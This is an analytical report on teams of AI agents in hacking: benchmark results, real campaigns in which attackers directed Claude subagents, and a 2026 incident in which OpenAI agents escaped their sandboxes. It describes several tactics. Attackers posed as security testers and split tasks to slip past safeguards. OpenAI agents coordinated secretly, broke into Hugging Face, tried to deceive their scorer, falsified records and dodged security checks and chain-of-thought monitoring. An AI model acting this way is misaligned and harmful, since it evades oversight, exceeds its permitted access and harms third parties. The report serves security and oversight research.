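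Other failures happened because the agents had no web browser. They failed every challenge that needed one, even though the planner had recognized the flaws. A browser would probably have helped the team solve more challenges, but it would have done the same for a single agent.

One challenge did seem suited to a team, because it required several actions almost simultaneously. The three designs worked strictly in sequence, so they were poorly equipped for it. Claude Code could have started several subagents at once, but it didn't identify the need to.

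A network of several machines is better than a single website for testing how far an attacker can get. Deng and colleagues used GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines where an attacker has to chain several steps together. With GPT-5, the single agent and two of the teams, PentestAgent and VulnBot, each compromised one machine. The third team, Cochise, compromised two, but its designers had given it specialized methods for this kind of network, so teamwork may not explain the extra machine.

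Deng and colleagues then built their own system, PentestGPT v2, which compromised four of the five machines. It estimates how difficult each line of attack will be, drops those that look hopeless and stores its findings outside the model's context. Some of the improvement may come from the newer models it ran on. But Deng and colleagues also tested the difficulty estimates separately, and these cut the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%.

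System design can therefore extend what a model achieves, but the important additions here were better planning and memory, which a single agent can also have. Huang and colleagues similarly found that none of their systems could intercept traffic between two machines until they had live monitoring, which let them react to changes in the network.

Teams and single agents both had difficulty combining several flaws. Peng and colleagues analyzed attempts at a challenge that required this, and only 16.67% completed the whole chain. They found that an explicit record of earlier discoveries helped. Such a record matters more for a team, because each member may know of only one flaw.

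### Zero Energy and the effect of stronger models

Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these experiments. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three more recent OpenAI models performed on a harder test. The institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. The test, a cyber range called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of the institute's earlier ranges planted a weak route for the models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route.

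GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

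The test conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the details:

- The institute turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords.
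- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left less to search, but also fewer ways in.

The models also had no internet access, which probably made the task harder. The institute regards the results as a lower bound on what these models can do and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

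The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the models and the network but does not specify whether each run used one agent or several. A model working "without human help" could still have used subagents. The published summary therefore provides evidence about the models, but not about whether a single agent does better than a team.

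That evidence is strong, however. On the same range, changing the model raised the success rate from zero to 100%, and no change of roles in the experiments above had nearly as large an effect. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular reports a smaller but still large improvement, from an average success rate of 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra on a test of complete attack workflows.

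Stronger models have also weakened some of the reasons for dividing work by role. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues thought current models were not capable of new kinds of exploitation that need creative reasoning. By December, the institute had seen both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools to get into Zero Energy. An agent that can do this for 15 hours may not need a separate planner to keep it on track.

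Extra roles can do little to improve the success rate on a test like Zero Energy, though some improvement may be possible, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. A team could mostly just make the work faster or cheaper. Roles may still help on larger networks, against active defenders or with weaker models. The larger relative gaps with GPT-4o suggest that they help weaker models most. If so, the attackers with the most to gain from teams may be those who run small open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them.

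### The price of speed

The case for parallel agents depends less on how capable the model is, because several copies can do more in an hour than even one excellent agent. The open question is what drawbacks come with the extra speed.

Suppose one agent finishes a job in 10 hours and costs $10 an hour, for a total of $100. Four agents that each run for 5 hours finish in half the time, but together they run for 20 hours and cost $200:

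4 agents × 5 hours × $10 = $200

The team spent 10 extra hours on work that the single agent didn't need to do. Each agent has to read its instructions and study the target, and some may follow leads that others have already ruled out. If the job divided perfectly, each agent would need only 2.5 hours and the total cost would still be $100.

Most jobs do not divide perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of agents, the team needs at least this fraction of the single agent's time:

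(1 − p) + p / n

If two-thirds of the work can run in parallel, four agents need 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the time one agent would take. Even a thousand agents would need at least a third of the time. Waiting for the sequential work does not have to raise the cost, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits. Four agents that finish in half the time may therefore cost twice as much as one, or about the same, depending on how much work they duplicate.

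Having several roles does not by itself save time. The roles that Bouchari and colleagues tested worked one after another, and the full team took almost three times as long as the single executor. Counting failed attempts, the team needed about 26 minutes per success and the executor 11, but each success cost about $1.00 with the team and $1.80 with the executor.

Parallel agents saved time in Anthropic's web research, but teams used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. An intrusion is also harder to divide among agents than web research is.

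Copies of an agent can also save time without dividing the work. Each can attempt the whole job independently, and the operator can stop the rest when one succeeds. Based on the results of Bouchari and colleagues, two attempts by the single executor would solve about 17.3 of the 30 challenges on average, compared with about 17.7 for one attempt by the full team. Two executors running side by side would take around 6 minutes, while the team would take 15, but they would cost $1.80 per challenge instead of the team's $0.59.

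The Zero Energy results allow a similar estimate for a longer operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Starting all 12 runs together and stopping them at the first success would have cost around $600, assuming every run cost about the same per hour. This would have taken about 10 hours less than the median run, at 3.6 times the price.

This approach works only if the operator can recognize a real success. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 frameworks reported an invented flag at least once, and using stronger models did not eliminate the problem. An operator who stopped every agent at the first claim of success might act on a false claim and stop an agent that was about to succeed.

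Agents can avoid some duplicated work by using each other's results. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one model saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same target. The two did not need to run at the same time, because the later model used what the earlier one had left behind. RAND warns that real attackers could benefit in the same way when an organization only partly repairs its systems after an attack.

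Whether speed is worth the extra money depends on the job. An authorized tester can usually wait until the next day for a result, but an intruder may have only a few hours before somebody notices, and $600 is little to pay for a better chance of finishing in time. Zero Energy can't show how much that chance would improve, because it had no security team that might notice the attack.

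## Agent teams directed by human attackers

Since November 2025, AI companies and security firms have described real attacks in which people directed teams of agents and had to decide which tasks to delegate to them. These cases are much harder to interpret than the experiments on practice networks, because nobody repeated the attacks with a single agent for comparison, and outsiders seldom see the logs.

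A company that provides a model can read what attackers asked it to do, but it often cannot see what they did with other tools. Security firms sometimes find a server that attackers left exposed and that still holds target lists and results, but they may not know which model the attackers used.

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a group it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the group in mid-September 2025. The attackers had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

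The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and passed them to Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the subagents did not receive the wider context. The framework also divided the work by target, working on several at once and keeping a separate context for each.

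It is less clear how much of the coordination Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestrator in one passage and as the "execution engine" of a larger automated system in another. That system's logic tracked progress, moved the attack from phase to phase and combined results from many sessions. If ordinary software did most of this, perhaps no single Claude context contained the whole operation.

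Claude also kept written records of what the agents had found and stolen, which let the attackers resume after an interruption or hand an operation to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the attackers passed their access to other teams once the first intrusions had produced the intelligence they wanted.

People chose the targets. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, puts the number of these decisions at four to six per hacking attempt. Two examples from Anthropic show how little time they took:

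| Task | Claude's part | Human's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes to review the findings and approve the exploitation |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes to review the findings and approve what to take |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, a category that excludes choosing the targets and probably also building the framework. Measured by time, the human share could be smaller, since a 10-minute review of a four-hour run is about 4% of the total. But the human decided during those 10 minutes whether the attack went ahead, so share of effort is a poor measure of who was in control.

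Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second. Nobody can type that fast, so the attackers must have automated the work. But the pace doesn't indicate how much the model decided for itself, because a simple script sending prepared requests is just as fast. Anthropic's more informative evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

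Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness when frameworks reported invented flags. However, the campaign ran on 2025 models, and later attackers added steps to catch such errors.

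The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not explain which signals it used. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. The company also began developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

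Parts of this account warrant skepticism. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could check against their own records, and gave no evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. Most of the attackers' tools were standard open-source programs, and most of the targets had no confirmed intrusion. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, but its entry relies on Anthropic's account and so does not independently confirm it. MITRE describes the attackers more cautiously, as "likely" linked to China.

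These objections mainly concern who the attackers were and how much they achieved. They cast less doubt on the description of how the agents divided the work, because Anthropic had direct access to Claude's side of the operation.

### GTG-10007

Ten months later, Anthropic concluded that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

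GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, ran what Anthropic calls a sustained espionage operation. The group routinely used "agent swarms", which were centrally directed despite the name. A lead agent split up reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in, then sent the parts to many subagents at once.

The group also divided its work at a higher level. It ran five workstreams in parallel:

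- intrusions
- reconnaissance of foreign governments
- the search for flaws in security products
- malware development
- systems for collecting intelligence

The workstreams shared tools and infrastructure. Stored records carried target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next, so a new session could start in the middle of the campaign.

Some of the work continued while the operators were away. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from websites, including public US military and government pages. Another workflow examined network equipment and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) in one month. Some of these may not have been real, since agents often overstate their findings. However, the group did confirm, in its own laboratory, several unknown flaws in a major security product.

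GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organizations. It took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The operators spent most of their time building the workflows and using the results. They stepped in during intrusions, for example after an automated workflow or a weak password had given them access to a network. The automated work covered targets around the world, but the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. The agents therefore let the group pursue many more targets than its members handled themselves.

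CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic, however, describes multiple operators, two of whom it identified as students, one of whom had previously interned at a security company. The case shows that a small group can run a broad program, but not that two beginners did it alone.

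### GTG-50020 and GTG-50029

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms before turning to AI companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of its earlier victims and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

GTG-50020 organized its agents in two ways. In the first, which Anthropic calls a human-directed loop, the operator defined the scope for each target, and a workflow delegated reconnaissance and exploitation to parallel agents. The workflow retested their findings and merged the confirmed ones into a growing report. This retesting addressed the kind of false claim that had slowed GTG-1002. The second used an open-source penetration-testing platform, whose worker agents looked for several kinds of website flaw and exploited them without supervision.

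The attackers broke into one AI vendor's systems and stole its API keys, which give a customer's software access to a model and determine who is billed for its use. They switched their own work to those keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one approach with small changes. They wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) who attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist's framework managed subagents with separate jobs. Some did reconnaissance before or after logging in to a target, some reviewed code, and some vetted findings from different AI models. The vetting role resembles the evaluator in published systems. Using several models may have prevented any single provider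 from observing all of the work.

This campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so its activity was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. The attacker stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. In another theft, the attacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The attacker also built a search engine for looking up people associated with the targeted movement.

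One person evidently did work that would once have required a team. The subagents' contribution is harder to judge, because Claude also wrote much of the attacker's software, a task that a single coding agent can do.

Anthropic reports that both attackers used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which already provide much of the structure needed to divide the work.

### Credential theft in under six hours

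SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case Google disclosed in September. An attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into an organization's cloud systems, then assembled a multi-agent framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. The operation compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google's evidence comes partly from Mandiant, its unit for investigating break-ins.

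The agents ran the scans and fixed technical problems as they arose, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. They also changed their network addresses without help from an operator. The person supplied the goal and the playbooks. The playbooks were ready before the agents started, so the six hours probably leave out some of the human preparation.

SiliconANGLE attributes the initial break-in to the attacker, while ITPro's opening attributes it to the agents. Neither account gives the number of agents or their roles. The case is good evidence that automated attacks can be fast, but it gives little indication of whether dividing the work made this one faster.

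At that point, Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. A suspected China-linked group had used Gemini, Google's model, to design an automated penetration-testing framework but had got no further than trying to build it.

### exploit_agent

Google's assessment changed within ten weeks. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, says attackers are increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran from end to end. They call the AI system exploit_agent.

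The system links several agents, some using leading companies' models and others using models the attackers host themselves. It monitors updates to widely used software, works out which flaw an update fixes and attacks computers that do not yet have the fix. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

According to Otto, no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both descriptions can be true if a person set up the system and the attack then ran without human approval. People did build the system and decide to use it, and a configuration file on the server included instructions for the user on where to enter API keys.

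How well the attacks worked is uncertain. The server held data stolen from victims, so some attacks had succeeded, but Google did not disclose how many organizations the attackers had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google found that some AI-generated exploits failed and that autonomous tools often left traces security teams could recognize.

### CyberStrikeAI

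The largest reported team had 44 agents. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, found it while examining three exposed servers that attackers had used against Japanese organizations. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the attackers on one server used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that divided the whole process among its agents, from reconnaissance to a final report.

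In a short period in October 2026, the agents tested at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI found a report in the same format for each organization, along with an index of the evidence. TrendAI concluded that the platform had produced these through a structured process, since an operator's own notes would have been less uniform.

The count of 44 agents depends heavily on what the designers call an agent. TrendAI describes what happened to the 19 organizations as "validation activity", which means checking whether suspected weaknesses are real, so these are not 19 confirmed breaches.

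On one of the other two servers, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool development. In a 24-day campaign, this attacker stole property and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data from a mapping server. On the other, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. Three servers are too few for a proper comparison, but the example of data theft that The Hacker News describes comes from a human-led attack, not from the team of 44.

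Several tools, including CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, let attackers use a team of agents without designing it themselves. An ARTEX user provides a target and an objective, and a planner distributes the work among other agents (Kidwai, 2026, *Google Issues Ominous Warning*). Attackers have used ARTEX against organizations in South Korea and Japan.

### Does orchestration separate high-risk from low-risk attackers?

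If anyone can download an agent team, an attacker's own skill may become a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 banned accounts, argue that orchestration, the ability to make AI carry out a chain of attack stages, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

They gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other:

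0.28² ≈ 0.08, or 8%

0.27² ≈ 0.07, or 7%

Accounts that used only the chat site, only the API or only coding tools also had similar risk profiles.

Lateral movement was the activity most strongly associated with high scores. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But lateral movement does not require orchestration, because a person can direct a single agent through it one command at a time.

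The direct evidence for orchestration comes mainly from one attacker, GTG-1002, whose list of techniques could not explain its top score. Guru and colleagues do not report a separate measure of orchestration for the other accounts. The score is also partly circular because it counts the model's contribution, so an attacker who leaves most of the work to agents will tend to score higher for that reason alone.

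Guru and colleagues' wording is more cautious in places. They write that the choice of techniques distinguishes the riskiest attackers now, and they expect the software around the model to become the main difference as those techniques spread. The prediction is reasonable, and the September 2026 cases fit it. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so we can't infer from them how often less dangerous attackers also use agent teams.

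The study provides evidence that the attackers Anthropic catches are becoming more dangerous. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### What people kept for themselves

In its September report, Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. These decisions depend on what the attacker wants. An agent can sort a stolen database by apparent value, but someone still has to decide whether to sell it, publish it or give it to an intelligence service.

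Agents' freedom could vary within one campaign. In GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, a person made each targeting decision, but agents modified the group's malware whenever security products detected it, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access without human involvement. "Autonomous" therefore describes particular tasks more accurately than the whole operation.

Anthropic reports that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it investigated. It believes that AI autonomy makes attacks faster and cheaper, but that the severity of the damage depends on many other factors.

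Lower costs can still change who gets attacked. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of earning $10,000 from a small company. The expected gain is $500:

0.05 × $10,000 = $500

An attack that isn't worth $2,000 of skilled labor can become worth attempting if agents can do the work for $100. This makes many more small organizations worthwhile targets, even if the damage to each victim is no worse than before.

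Speed can also increase the damage from a single breach, because defenders have less time to stop it. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. After breaching one software provider, one of them took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for more than 40 companies' systems. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A slower attacker might have taken just as much, but the victims would have been more likely to notice in time.

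The attackers mostly used familiar techniques. Anthropic lists stolen credentials, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing, and found that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. Some attackers, including GTG-10007, did find new flaws, but searching for unknown flaws is an old method. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers mostly exploit known problems that nobody has fixed, but do so faster and on a larger scale. TrendAI says that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Ordinary security measures, such as installing updates promptly and controlling passwords better, therefore still protect against many of these teams.

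### How reliable the reports are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, security products or both. A security firm benefits when customers take a threat seriously. An AI company has mixed incentives, because a report of misuse can embarrass it but also advertise its model's abilities and its own vigilance. Anthropic argues in its account of GTG-1002 that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defense. Google described its own AI defense products alongside its November warning. These interests are a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "unprecedented", though they do not make the cases false.

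The published cases are also a selective sample. Anthropic says its September cases are not typical misuse, so the reports may exaggerate how common agent teams are among ordinary attackers. They may also miss some of the most careful attackers, because those who avoid commercial models are harder to find. SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by one China-linked group that ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, away from model providers' monitoring.

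Most news articles about these accounts retell the same company reports, so they add little confirmation. Anthropic does cite some outside support, a July 2026 Microsoft report on the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests. Outsiders can confirm a method like that from its effects on victims, but they would find it much harder to check how the attackers divided the work between people and agents.

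Anthropic and Google both found attackers using PentAGI, and Google and TrendAI both reported malicious use of CyberStrikeAI. Because separate companies reported the same tools, it is very likely that attackers are using ready-made agent teams, even where the details of a particular breach come from only one company.

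## Cooperation that nobody assigned: the OpenAI agents of 2026

In the attacks described so far, a person set up the team and chose its goal. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing began to exchange messages and divide up work without being told to, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work in isolation. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

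The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on August 26, along with a longer technical report. On the same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI set the period under study and could redact confidential material, but it did not pay the investigators.

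### From stray notes to a message board

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents' code can reach. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal storage service. Many agents shared a login to it, so one agent could read what another had written there.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 8, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the online documents it needed. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. On May 12, another agent left a note asking others to upload a file it was missing. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly using information from the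 notes.

Sources differ on when the episode began. OpenAI's public timeline starts with the note of May 12, while *The Great Escape* (Fetterman 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, gives June. OpenAI's dates are more reliable for activity on its own servers because they come from the server records.

OpenAI's training probably encouraged this cooperation. The company trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent and good at teamwork. OpenAI thinks this training led models to cooperate even on tasks where the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

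### The break-in at Hugging Face

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

One of these was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with enough budget to run for days, and switched off many safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board they built next.

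That board began when an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that others were using Artifactory and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

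The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they assumed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

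On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, first to read confidential information and then to run their own commands. In under 13 hours they went from one part of one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

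OpenAI describes the search for solutions to copy as a primary driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more. Wijk's team used AI agents to analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most had both motives.

### How the agents divided the work

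Some agents looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and others handled communication. Coordinators emerged, although nobody had appointed an orchestrator. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. Other agents led the Hugging Face attack.

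The agents also developed rules for working together. They could veto a plan or ask others to hold off, and some created personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. They had no controlled comparison, but one example is convincing. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot find out what the scorer does next. Some agents used the board to arrange for information about the scoring process to reach the others after their own runs had ended.

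### Who noticed, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its own systems.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed what | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| June 27 | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual scanning, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
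| July 5 | OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations two days later |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It locked the agents out and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

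Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that connecting several of them revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the job because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. It concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model the system used.

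On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

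Poor communication within OpenAI was part of the problem. Responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were not aware of its existence or importance. OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. If OpenAI is right, reading each agent's reasoning separately might have been enough to alert staff, without connecting the logs. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' recall, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

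OpenAI has since made several changes:

- It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- It is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and limiting the shared services they can reach.
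- It is writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, and these cover unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs.
- It is training models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### The websites that researchers found in September

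On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, had pieced the posts together. The agents used 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents may be different, since one agent can use several names.

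The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, tbreak (2026) reports. The first attempt came a day before the first note on Artifactory, which suggests the behavior did not depend on one badly protected server. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer, according to TechSpot.

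OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that the company called it a misalignment incident, meaning the agents had departed from human instructions or safety limits. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

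More websites soon came to light, but nobody has a complete count. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that found more than 10 previously undisclosed sites. Von Arx's group found credible signs of agents on 23 previously unreported sites, according to a report carried by Euronext. These lists may overlap. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa (Fortune, 2026).

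Reuters says the behavior on the additional sites did not amount to hacking. The findings therefore show that unassigned cooperation was more common than OpenAI had disclosed, but not that there were more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

News reports often describe the agents as colluding, but it helps to separate three ideas:

- Coordination means that agents' actions fit together, as when they work from a shared task list.
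- Cooperation means that agents work toward a shared goal.
- Collusion means that agents cooperate secretly against someone, or something, that oversees them.

The assignments, holds and vetoes are clear evidence of coordination. The coordination was far from perfect, since agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

The evidence for cooperation is also strong. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments for the group. Such sacrifices could be smaller than they seem. Agents that had already seen their flag assumed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

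More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the Hugging Face attack took part, but a few refused on ethical grounds. In another case, an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea.

Whether the agents colluded depends on the overseer in question. Many clearly tried to deceive the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% managed to falsify some recorded actions, though the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step.

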